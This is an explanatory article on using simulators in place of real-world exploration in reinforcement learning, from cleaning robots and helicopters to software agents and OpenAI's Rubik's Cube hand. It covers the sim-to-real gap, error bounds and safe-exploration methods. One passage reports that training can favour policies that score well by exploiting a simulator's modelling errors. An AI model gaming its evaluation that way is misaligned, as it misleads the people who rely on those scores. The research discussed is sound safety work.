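# Simulation as a substitute for real-world exploration, from robots to language-model agents

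## Trial and error, simulators and the gap to reality

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a robot, or a program that takes actions) improves by trying things and receiving a numerical score for the results. A simulator is an artificial version of the setting where the agent will eventually act. Engineers let agents practise in simulators because it is fast and cheap, and nothing real breaks. But no simulator matches the world exactly, so an agent that behaves well in simulation may behave differently outside it.

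### Learning by trial and error

At any moment, a cleaning robot and the house it works in are in some *state*, which includes the robot's position, its battery charge, where the dirt lies and whether the vase on the hall table is intact. The robot picks an *action*, such as driving forward half a metre, and a *transition* to a new state follows. The transition is partly random, since a wheel may slip on a wet tile. The robot then receives a *reward*, such as one point for each patch of floor it cleans. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the next action from what the robot observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the rewards, and usually a discount factor γ, a number below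 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, the robot does not know the transition probabilities. To learn them, it needs *exploration*, which means sometimes taking actions that do not look best given what it knows. For example, a robot that never goes under the sofa won't learn that dirt gathers there. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) explains that an agent may never find the best behaviour if it explores too little, but gives up reward if it explores too much.

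A robot that learns by trial and error may also fall down a staircase and break. A state that an agent can never leave is called an absorbing state, and lying broken at the bottom of the stairs is close to one. Much of the classical theory excludes this case. Kearns and Singh first prove their result for processes in which a policy's long-run average reward does not depend on where it starts, so early mistakes do not reduce what the agent can eventually earn. They extend the result to other processes by redefining the best performance that can be expected of a learner. Earlier work that they discuss gave the agent a "reset" button that returned it to a starting state at any time.

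A large part of a simulator's appeal is that it can be reset, unlike a real house. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, say that training mostly stays in simulators because real-world data are scarce and the consequences of harmful actions are unbearable. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already proposed doing as much of the dangerous exploration as possible in simulation.

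### Kinds of simulator

In robotics the usual simulator is a physics engine, a program that uses the equations of mechanics to compute how bodies move and collide, and often also what a camera would see. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that current engines simulate thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. With such an engine, a thousand simulated copies of the cleaning robot can fall down stairs in one afternoon.

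Recorded logs of real operation can also serve as a simulator. An engineer can replay the log and check what a new policy would have done at each point, but the log records only the consequences of the old policy's actions. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) describes a common remedy, which is to fit a model of transitions and rewards to the log and compute the new policy's value in that model. But if the robot never went near the stairs under the old policy, the model has no data about what happens there.

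For agents that act through software, the simulator is a synthetic environment, such as a working clone of a shop, an airline desk or an office system. One example is τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes how the agent talks to a simulated customer and calls tools that read and change a realistic database, across 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The agent passes a task only if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and its replies contain the information the customer asked for. The code actually runs, so an order the agent cancels stays cancelled in the database.

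Two further kinds of simulator are learned instead of built. The first, a world model, is a neural network that learns from past data to predict what the agent will observe after each action. DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4, which *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reviews, train agents entirely inside such a model. The second is a language model that stands in for the environment. Given a tool call, it writes a response that a real tool might have returned. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, showed that this can supply feedback for training without access to the real data or interfaces. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), the language model also consults a "worldbook", which the system reconstructs from recorded interactions, and keeps a running memory of the state so that earlier actions affect later responses. *EnvSimBench* (2026)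 argues that this approach assumes the generated feedback is accurate enough for training, which few people have checked.

How accurate a simulator must be depends on whether it is used to train a policy or to test one, since an error that is harmless in one use can invalidate the other. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent learning to call a weather service. Whether the simulated service reports light rain and 52 °F in Seattle matters less than whether the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, and reads the answer correctly. But wrong weather would spoil a test of whether an agent warns a hiker about a storm. Training carries its own risk because it favours any behaviour that raises the score, even if the behaviour works only because of a simulator error. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may do very well in simulation simply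 by exploiting modelling inaccuracies. Testing the policy in the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

### The gap and its four sources

The sim-to-real gap, in the definition that Da and colleagues use and that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, carry over to software, is

G = (result in simulation) − (result in reality),

for one policy and one measure, computed the same way on both sides. If the robot cleans 98% of the floor in simulation and 90% in the house, G is 8 percentage points. With a measure of harm, such as breakages per week, the sign turns round and a negative G is the bad news.

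G depends on the policy and the measure as well as the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues separate the difference between two environments from the difference between a policy's results in them, and point out that the second can be small while the first is large, provided the policy is robust to whatever differs. I think a small G can easily mislead when the measure is an average. A policy could have a G of zero on floor coverage and still behave differently at the stairs in simulation than in reality.

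Both Da and colleagues and Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four elements of the decision process.

An **observation** gap arises when the agent perceives the same situation differently in simulation and in reality. Simulated depth sensors tend to return clean distances with simple random noise, whereas real ones lose data at the edges of objects, such as stairs. For software agents, Liu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% with English instructions to 28.5% with Chinese ones. Models in that study often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but then copied Chinese words into fields where the tool accepts only English.

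**Action.** The same command has different effects in simulation and in reality. Most simulated motors deliver the commanded torque at once, but real motors lag and have dead zones in which small commands do nothing. In a software example, OpenAI's agent toolkit froze when two servers offered tools under the same name. This case comes from *AgentRobustBench*, for which Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected fault reports from the public repositories of agent software.

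In a **transition** gap, the same action in the same state leads to a different next state in reality than in the simulator. A robot's battery voltage drops with load and age, which reduces the maximum force its motors can produce, but engineers rarely model batteries. Real web services time out, reject requests that come too fast, or return incomplete responses. Zhou and colleagues cite LangChain, a popular framework that had no time limit by default, so an agent could hang indefinitely on a slow tool.

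The reward gap arises when the score leaves out or misstates what people care about. A simulator records every collision exactly and can subtract points for each one, while a real robot's sensors may not detect that it has brushed a vase. For software agents, a grader that checks only whether the answer is right leaves out the operator's fees and waiting time.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to measure how much each source lowers accuracy. They introduced 22 kinds of fault into 199 short tool-use tasks and ran 21 models. Observation faults lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, action faults mostly by 10 to 20, transition faults by about 30 and reward faults by about 40. Larger models did not reliably do better. These results rank the models' sensitivity to the faults tested, but they do not estimate G in live use, because the first tool call in every transition test failed by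 design. The observation faults were typos and paraphrases, which are much milder than a change of language. The "reward" faults altered the descriptions of the tools' cost and speed, so they could equally be classed as observation faults. The four sources are a useful checklist, but they overlap.

Replacing only one part of a simulation with its real counterpart isolates that part's contribution to the gap more cleanly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) kept the agent, the grading and 165 τ-bench tasks fixed and replaced the simulated customers with people.

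### How small errors accumulate

If a simulator gets each transition almost right, how far off can a safety test in it be after a thousand steps?

To answer this, we need a way to measure "almost right". For a given state and action, the simulator and the real world each have a probability distribution over the next state. The overlap between the two distributions is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The *total variation distance* is one minus this overlap. If a wheel slips with probability 0.0002 in the simulator and 0.0003 in the house, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.0001. Let e be the largest such distance over all states and actions.

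Suppose two robots follow the same policy from the same starting state, one in the simulator and one in the house. A technique called coupling draws their random outcomes jointly, so that each robot's outcomes, taken alone, follow the probabilities of its own environment, but the two robots' outcomes match as often as possible.

1. While the two robots have had identical histories, they observe the same things, and a shared random draw makes the policy choose the same action for both.
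2. Their next states then agree with a probability equal to the overlap, which is at least 1 − e.
3. After H steps their histories are still identical with probability at least (1 − e)^H.
4. If the histories are identical, either both robots have met with disaster or neither has.

So the chance of a disaster within H steps can differ between simulation and reality by at most the chance that the robots have separated:

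1 − (1 − e)^H.

With e = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, this comes to about 9.5%. At one action per second, 1,000 steps is less than seventeen minutes of cleaning. A policy that never fails in simulation could therefore still have up to a 9.5% chance of failing in reality over that time. Inferring from a finite number of runs that it never fails in simulation is a separate statistical problem. Over 10,000 steps, the limit rises to 63%. Certifying a failure chance of at most 1% over 1,000 steps would require e to be about 0.00001.

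Lobel and Parr prove the central inequality directly, showing that after t steps the simulated and real distributions over states still overlap by at least (1 − e)^t. (Their symbol for the error stands for twice the total variation distance.) *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the simpler bound H × e, capped at 1, which gives 10% for the same numbers.

These results descend from the *simulation lemma* of Kearns and Singh, who studied when a learner can trust a model built from its own experience. If every transition probability and average reward in the model is close enough to the truth, any policy's return over T steps is nearly the same in the model as in reality. For undiscounted returns, this covers only policies whose average return settles quickly enough. The permitted error is inversely proportional to the square of the product of the number of states, T and the largest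 possible return. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) splits the lemma much as the coupling argument does, first comparing whole trajectories and then breaking the difference down into errors at each step.

In the modern form that Lobel and Parr quote, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no error in the rewards, the value of a policy can be off by at most γe/(1 − γ)². The effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count, is 1/(1 − γ), so the bound grows with the square of the horizon, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) stresses. This is faster growth than H × e, but the largest possible value also grows with the horizon, so as a share of that value the bound is again about the horizon times e.

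For larger errors, the old form is uninformative. With γ = 0.999 and e = 0.01, it allows an error of 9,990 in a value that can never exceed 1,000, because it counts the same lost probability repeatedly. Lobel and Parr's version gives about 909. For training, they show that a policy that is optimal in the simulator falls short of the best real policy by at most twice the bound for testing.

A better proof from the same premise cannot shrink these numbers. Lobel and Parr show this with a two-state process that applies easily to the robot. In the simulator, a safe robot stays safe, but in the house it has a probability e at every step of becoming permanently unsafe. The probability that this has happened after H steps is exactly 1 − (1 − e)^H. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from how one trains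 the simulator, since tighter analysis cannot help.

Still, 9.5% is a worst case rather than a forecast. The bound applies the largest error found anywhere to every step, and it counts every divergence as a disaster, though most are harmless, such as a ball of dust rolling left instead of right. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the simulator, so a simulator that is wrong only about stairs adds little to the bound for a policy that avoids them. Total variation is also a harsh measure for continuous motion. If the simulator and the house were both deterministic and the robot's final positions in the two differed by a tenth of a millimetre, the distance would be 1, its maximum, and the bound would be uninformative.

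The larger practical problem is that e is seldom known. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* notes that the maximum error over all states and actions is hard to assess. To measure it directly, the real robot would have to take every action in every state many times, including at the top of the stairs. The simulator was supposed to replace this exploration. In Kearns and Singh's analysis, the number of visits each state needs grows with the fourth power of the number of states and of the horizon.

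Partial checks are easier in software. *EnvSimBench* compares a language model's predictions with transitions from executable environments. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* takes the actions that agents chose in the simulated environment, replays them in the real one, and counts how many are still valid. Both checks average over a sample of transitions, which can easily miss one that occurs once in 10,000 steps.

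## The 2016 proposal to explore in simulation, and its precedents

In one paragraph of a long paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) proposed moving dangerous exploration into simulators. The paper describes five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed machine-learning systems. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. Under "safe exploration", one of the five problems, the robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

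The usual exploration methods don't distinguish between losing a few points in a video game and falling down the stairs, which may do permanent damage. With epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent picks a random action a fixed share of the time. R-max treats every action the agent has not tried enough as if it gave the highest possible reward, so a cleaning robot using it would go to the top of the stairs because it had never been there. Methods that follow one exploratory plan over many steps could do even more damage, because they can take the robot to the far end of a building, which a random walk seldom reaches.

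Engineers often hand-code a safeguard against dangerous exploration. For example, a learning helicopter that comes too near the ground can switch to a fixed routine that makes it climb. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

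"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes six broader remedies. Engineers could have the agent explore in simulation, train it to avoid rare disasters rather than to maximize average reward, start its training from an expert's demonstrations, let it explore freely only where every mistake is recoverable, allow only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, or have a human check risky actions first.

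According to the passage on simulation, exploring more in simulation leaves less opportunity for catastrophe in the world, though some real exploration will probably always be necessary because no simulator captures complex situations perfectly. The passage also suggests that an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more cautiously in reality. For systems that keep learning after release, it raises the problem of how to update their policies safely from simulated experience that is partly wrong. The paper reports no experiments on these claims, but earlier work in robotics is relevant to them.

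### Fewer chances of catastrophe

Helicopters were a natural test case because a crash can destroy the machine. In the 2000s, Andrew Ng, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues recorded a human pilot's flights, fitted a model of the helicopter's motion to the recordings, and trained a controller in the model before trying it in the air. The pilot had done the real-world exploration, and the model was reliable only for the kinds of flight the pilot had flown.

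Roboticists already knew that success in simulation might not carry over to real robots. Rodney Brooks's 1992 paper *Artificial Life and Real Robots* called it "a near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, because real sensors and motors behave very differently from simulated ones.

In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey of the University of Sussex tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved and fitted a simulator to the measurements. In the simulator, they used artificial evolution to produce neural-network controllers, repeatedly scoring many controllers, then recombining and randomly altering the better ones. Each run made a thousand evaluations of 40 simulated seconds, which would have taken about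 eleven hours on the real robot but took an hour or less on a workstation.

They evolved controllers in simulation with no random noise, with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and with twice as much. They then scored each controller out of 10 for how closely its behaviour on the real robot matched its behaviour in simulation. Each figure is an average over five controllers.

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
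|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The experimenters gave these scores by eye, so the averages are rough, but the individual failures are instructive. One controller from the noiseless simulator avoided obstacles by turning exactly ninety degrees each time, which kept it circling the simulated arena indefinitely. It was "blind" on one side, which didn't matter on that exact path, but on the real robot its turns varied and it drove into things. A controller from the doubly noisy simulator needed the extra noise to push both of its light sensors over a threshold at once. On the real robot, which was less noisy, it jittered on the spot and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

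Neither controller put anything at risk while it was evolving. The problems appeared on the real robot, after exploration had ended. Simulation therefore reduces harm during learning, but some of the danger can move to deployment, and a good score in simulation does not rule that out. Jakobi and colleagues still thought Brooks was too pessimistic, and suggested that he had worked with very different machines. They also admitted that the Khepera was probably far easier to simulate than most robots.

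### The exploration that remains

Whether a robot still needs real-world exploration after simulation depends on the task. In an earlier project that Jakobi and colleagues describe, Khepera controllers transferred badly from simulation, but a few more generations of evolution on the real robot corrected them. This supports the 2016 paper's expectation that some real-world exploration will still be needed.

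Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, found a way to avoid the extra generations. A controller will work in reality despite the simulator's flaws if it relies only on the features that the simulator models on purpose and tolerates the errors in them. To evolve such controllers, Jakobi randomly varied everything else from one trial to the next, so that a controller that relied on it would eventually score badly. He also varied the deliberately modelled features slightly. The variation had to come between trials because controllers can learn to depend on noise that is always present, as the light seeker had.

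In one experiment, a Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on its left or right, and had to turn to the same side at the T-junction ahead. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and did not model the junction properly. It treated the walls as an endless straight corridor, which is all that short-range sensors can detect almost everywhere in the maze, and it made the readings at the junction unreliable. Controllers that succeeded consistently in this crude simulator were very robust on the real robot. The method is an early form of what is now called domain randomization. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* reports that controllers transfer better when the simulated errors of different sensors are partly correlated.

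These results count against "always", at least for small tasks. But Jakobi knew the maze and could decide which features mattered. A controller can safely ignore how the walls look at a junction but not a staircase, and if the designer leaves the stairs out of the simulation, randomizing everything else will not add them.

Exploring in the real world after simulation is still risky. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, gives the example of a robot that walks well in simulation but somewhat worse in reality. Engineers may want to improve its gait by trying small changes on the real robot, but a small change to a safe policy is not guaranteed to be safe, and the robot may fall and break.

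### Learning about danger in advance

An agent that has learned about danger in simulation still needs a precise rule for being cautious outside it. Moldovan and Abbeel had proposed one in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). In an *ergodic* environment, the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. An environment where a helicopter can crash is not ergodic, because the crashed helicopter cannot recover on its own. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore define safety as the ability to return to the starting state. A policy is δ-safe if, when the operator recalls the agent at an unpredictable moment, some return policy brings it back with probability at least δ.

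The agent does not know which world it is in, so it assigns probabilities to a range of possible worlds, and a single return policy must work in all of them. Suppose a rover could drive into a crater with two ramps, one of which is a trap, and each is equally likely to be the good one. A way out exists in both possible worlds, but driving in is unsafe because the rover does not know which ramp to take.

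Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large problem efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easy to compute. It plans in the average of the possible worlds and applies a penalty to each action. The penalty is the average total variation distance between each world's prediction and the average prediction, so it is larger for actions whose predicted outcomes vary more across the worlds.

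In an invented example, a rover must cross two patches of a slope to get home. In one possible world the slope always holds, and in the other each patch gives way with probability 0.2 and the rover is lost. Both worlds are equally likely, so the true chance of getting home is the average of 1 and 0.8², which is 0.82. In the average of the two worlds, each patch gives way with probability 0.1, and the penalty per patch is also 0.1. The algorithm's estimate is then 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1) − 0.1 = 0.62. If the operator requires a chance of at least δ = 0.8, the algorithm rules out the trip even though it is safe enough. Moldovan and Abbeel accept this limitation and describe their method as guaranteed safe but possibly suboptimal.

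In tests that included simulated Martian terrain, the method explored better than standard methods. Avoiding traps can improve exploration because a rover stuck in a crater learns nothing more. Mars suits the problem because signals from Earth take too long for an operator to intervene. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) used the same setting, with elevation models from an orbiting camera at one-metre resolution. It points out that every step beyond the ground known to be safe uses up part of a "probability budget" for failure, so a guarantee that covers many steps makes the rover overly cautious.

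Randomized versions of a simulator could serve as the possible worlds in such a calculation, and differences between their predictions would make the agent cautious in reality. But if every version leaves out the same danger, their predictions will not differ over it, and the agent will receive no penalty for it. Lehman observes that the simulated worlds of evolutionary robotics are nearly always so bare that the robot cannot damage itself or anything of value. An agent therefore cannot learn about breakage in them.

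Unlike a hand-written list of dangers, a simulator can produce falls and collisions that nobody thought of, because its physics engine computes them from general laws. But it can do this only for the objects and forces that someone built in. A simulator that doesn't model electricity, for example, won't show that putting a wet mop in an outlet is dangerous. Lehman argues that learning what is unsafe takes an accurate model that identifies catastrophes, labelled examples of every cause of danger, or experience under an overseer who can intervene. All three require human knowledge or attention.

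### Updating from imperfect data

A robot that keeps learning after release can learn from both simulated runs of its newest policy and real-world logs of an older one. Amodei and colleagues presented combining the two as an open research problem.

Logs and simulated runs are each hard to use alone. One standard way to use logs is to weight each recorded run by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, that run gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. The estimate then depends on a handful of runs. Simulated runs avoid this problem, but their errors can build up with every step, as in the coupling argument above.

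Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm handles part of the problem. After every real step, it updates the probabilities of the possible worlds and plans again, still under the return condition. The guarantee depends on those probabilities being sensible. The method ran on grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, a much simpler setting than one where a neural network reads camera images.

### Environments with distinct pitfalls

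Amodei and colleagues also asked for a suite of toy environments in which careless agents come to harm but clever ones can anticipate the danger. They knew of the Mars simulations and of helicopter competitions, but worried that agents would overfit to the specific catastrophes in each. The suite should therefore contain many conceptually different pitfalls, both physical and abstract, and a single agent design should eventually learn to avoid them all.

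Researchers have built parts of the suite that the 2016 paper described. AI Safety Gridworlds, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2017, is a set of small grid puzzles, each about a different safety problem. In the one on safe exploration, the agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water. In OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in 2019, simulated robots move among hazards, and safety violations are counted separately from the reward. Neither is as broad as the paper proposed, because the gridworlds include only one puzzle about exploration and Safety Gym's hazards are all physical. In 2019, Lehman was still urging evolutionary roboticists to adopt the gridworlds or to add deep holes and fragile objects to their own mazes.

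Meanwhile, the Mars test stayed in use. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), a simulated rover moves over a 40 by 30 grid cut from a real elevation map, and any slope steeper than 25° counts as unsafe. The rover predicts heights with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here assumes nearby places have similar elevations. This assumption suits hillsides, where danger increases gradually, but not abrupt hazards such as electrical outlets. The slope rule also misses loose sand on level ground, which can trap a rover. The overfitting that Amodei and colleagues feared could thus affect an algorithm's design as well as an agent's training.

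### Objections of principle

Some critics doubt that practice in simulation could ever be enough. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, raises three problems with training in a sandbox, meaning a safe, isolated environment. First, no simulation models every relevant feature, so some risk of extreme harm always remains after release. Second, the agent should keep learning in the world, where it will again try things that may be catastrophic. Third, its designers lose control over what it learns from, as happened when Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up racist remarks from its users. Amodei and colleagues had already granted that simulators are imperfect and that real exploration will continue. The loss of control over the data is a further problem that applies to any system that learns in public.

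Barrington proposes absolute constraints as a reply to all three. The agent refuses certain acts, such as killing, however much value it expects from them. It rounds the expected violation so that tiny risks, such as the danger of driving to the supermarket, count as zero and don't paralyse it. Barrington argues that the agent loses little by never exploring the forbidden acts, since they are almost never the best choice.

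Rounding is awkward for exploration because an agent could split one forbidden risk into a thousand steps that each round to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent uses up risk, which resembles the rover's probability budget. A harder problem is that the agent has to recognise a forbidden act before committing it. If an inaccurate simulator led it to believe that putting a wet mop in an outlet was safe, it would estimate the risk as near zero and the constraint would not stop it.

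Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current situation, even if that situation is the bottom of a pit. If no course of action in the real environment earns near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 such an agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning no longer able to bring about its own destruction.

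1. Suppose the agent keeps having the opportunity to carry out some plan but gives it up after n tries.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one up to that point, but would pay maximal reward for ever after one more try.
3. An agent that never makes that try does badly in this other environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every plan again and again without limit.
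4. If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)^k, which shrinks to zero.

This also applies to an agent that has practiced in a simulator. However many simulated falls the agent has had, an environment in which its next real fall leads to endless reward is still computable, so the guarantee has to cover that environment.

Giving up the guarantee avoids the problem. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which an agent can always take a reward of 1/2 or try a second action, which may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time or may never give any. An agent that acts on its probabilities values an early try at 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying. After a failed try at step 100, another try has a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. Simulated experience could have the same effect by making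 an agent confident that falls are never worth trying.

It is also unclear how much the theorem matters in practice. It concerns an unlimited future and gives no time by which the disaster must happen. An agent in a room where nothing can destroy it already counts as incapacitated, though Cohen and colleagues admit that the word does not suit a chess program.

Their own alternative, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a human pilot or surgeon. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability of handing over falls to zero with time. In the long run it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and in a simple environment with traps it did better than a weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor need not be an expert but must be trustworthy. In complex environments, Cohen and colleagues prefer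 this arrangement to a human veto over risky actions, because a person may fail to recognise the danger when an agent begins a sequence of actions that the person would never happen to take.

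## OpenAI's robot hand: training on randomized physics

In October 2019, OpenAI's robotics team reported that a policy trained only in simulation could turn the faces of a real Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered robot hand. They used domain randomization, which means training across many versions of a simulator with varied physics or appearance, so that the real world resembles one more version. Jakobi had used the same idea in 1997 to steer a two-wheeled robot down a corridor. A hand is much harder to simulate because its fingers keep making and breaking contact with the cube, and a small error in the simulated friction changes where the cube goes next.

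### From varied pictures to varied physics

The first projects to combine the idea with deep learning varied the simulated camera images. Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone to fly by camera using only computer-rendered scenes, and in 2017 Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects in images the same way. Both groups used crude graphics and varied the lighting, textures and camera position instead of trying to make the pictures realistic.

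Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied the physics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. Let μ be a list of physical parameters, such as masses and friction, and let ρ be the distribution from which training draws a new μ at the start of each episode. Training then looks for the policy π that maximizes

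E over μ ~ ρ of [ E( r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} | π, μ ) ].

The inner expectation is the policy's average total reward in one version of the simulator, and the outer expectation averages that value over the versions. In this task the reward was −1 for every step the puck was off target and 0 otherwise.

The list had 95 parameters with wide ranges. Each segment of the arm could weigh between a quarter of its default mass and four times as much, and the damping of a joint could be anything from a fifth of its default to twenty times. The team did little to match the simulator to the real arm, and the same commands moved the two arms visibly differently. They compared four policies:

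| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized, with the last eight states and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomized, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The contrast between randomized and ordinary training is clear even with so few trials. The advantage of memory over a short history is less certain, because the 19-point difference could partly be chance.

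Memory should help because the arm cannot observe friction or mass directly. If it pushes the puck and the puck slides further than expected, the table is slippery or the puck is light, and the next push should be gentler. A policy without memory has only the puck's current position, so it has to use one compromise push for all pucks. Peng and colleagues used an LSTM, a neural network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. The LSTM did not receive the values of μ. During training, those went only to a second network, which evaluated the policy's actions and was not used on the real arm.

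Peng and colleagues also retrained the policy with some parameters held fixed. Real-world success fell to 64% with a fixed mass for each arm segment and to 48% with fixed puck friction. Less obvious omissions lowered it further. Success was 29% without variation in the time between actions, which imitates a slow controller, and 25% without sensor noise.

### Letting the ranges grow

Domain randomization still required people to choose the ranges. In 2018, OpenAI's team spent months adjusting them and checking the results on the robot to get the hand to turn a plain block to requested orientations. The resulting policy was also fragile. It first averaged 18.8 turns in a row before dropping the block or getting stuck, but only 4.0 when the team ran it again in 2019, after changes to the hardware and the simulator.

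In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the manual adjustment with automatic domain randomization (ADR).

1. Every parameter starts with a range of zero width, at a value calibrated to the real hand. At first there is only one version of the simulator.
2. In about half of the practice episodes, the algorithm picks one parameter at random and sets it to the lower or upper edge of its current range. It draws all the other parameters from their own ranges.
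3. It counts how many moves the policy completes in that episode and stores the count with the others for the same edge.
4. Once an edge has 240 counts, the algorithm averages them. If the average is at least 20, it moves the edge outward by a small step. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the edge inward. Otherwise the edge stays where it is. Then the counting for that edge starts again.
5. In the remaining episodes, the algorithm draws every parameter from its range. The policy trains on both kinds of episode.

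The ranges widen gradually. A real Rubik's Cube is about 57 mm wide, and each outward step raises the upper limit on the simulated cube's width by 0.3%, or less than a fifth of a millimetre. By the end of training, the range was 49 to 66 mm, with the upper limit a net of about fifty outward steps from its starting point. The range for gravity, which is about 9.8 m/s² on Earth, had widened to between 6 and 14 m/s².

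Starting with narrow ranges also made training faster. New policies trained on wide ranges from the beginning learned more slowly the wider the ranges were. The team suspected that with very wide ranges, an untrained policy would succeed too rarely to learn at all.

ADR can widen only the ranges of parameters that someone has built into the simulator. To imitate effects that nobody had modelled, Akkaya and colleagues added a small neural network with random weights, redrawn for every episode. The network partly overrode the motor commands and pushed on the pieces of the cube. In tests of transfer from one simulator to another, it worked better than a network trained to make the policy fail, which they attributed to the greater variety of its disturbances.

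### Thirteen thousand years with a cube

The simulated cube had 26 pieces with 66 ways to move. The policy received a reward for bringing the cube closer to the requested position, 5 points for completing a move, and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. It trained for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, accumulating about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Much of that time came before the policy was any good, but dropping the cube in simulation did no damage. Amodei and colleagues had expected this benefit from simulated exploration.

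A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, computed the sequence of moves that would solve the cube. The policy only had to carry them out, either by flipping the cube to bring another face to the top or by turning the top face a quarter-turn. A separate vision network, also trained only in simulation, estimated the cube's position from three cameras. In most tests, sensors inside a modified cube measured the angles of the faces.

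To measure success, the team gave the hand a solved cube and had it carry out a standard competition scramble, which is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled cube. The full sequence took 43 moves, with 26 quarter-turns and 17 flips. The team tested each policy ten times on the same sequence.

| Policy | Source of face angles | Average moves completed | First half (22 moves) | Full scramble (43 moves) |
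|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months of training | Sensors in cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | Sensors in cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best result, 20%, is two successes out of ten, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. But the test was unusually hard, because the cube needed 26 quarter-turns, the most any cube can need, and almost all need fewer. Even a small failure rate also compounds over a long sequence. If every move had the same independent chance of failure, a policy that failed on one move in 27 would complete all 43 only a fifth of the time.

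The team studied the effect of wider ranges more closely on the block, where they could compare simulation with reality. They tested every policy in simulation on the old, manually chosen ranges. A policy trained on those ranges averaged 42.5 turns in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. One trained with ADR, using the same training time and computing power, averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The sim-to-real gap was 39.8 turns for the first policy and 27.2 for the second. Choosing between them by simulation score would have meant picking the policy that did much worse on the real hand.

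Randomization made an even bigger difference for vision. Without it, the vision network misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees on simulated images and by 129 degrees on real ones. With it, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees, so the network was slightly worse in simulation but became usable on real images.

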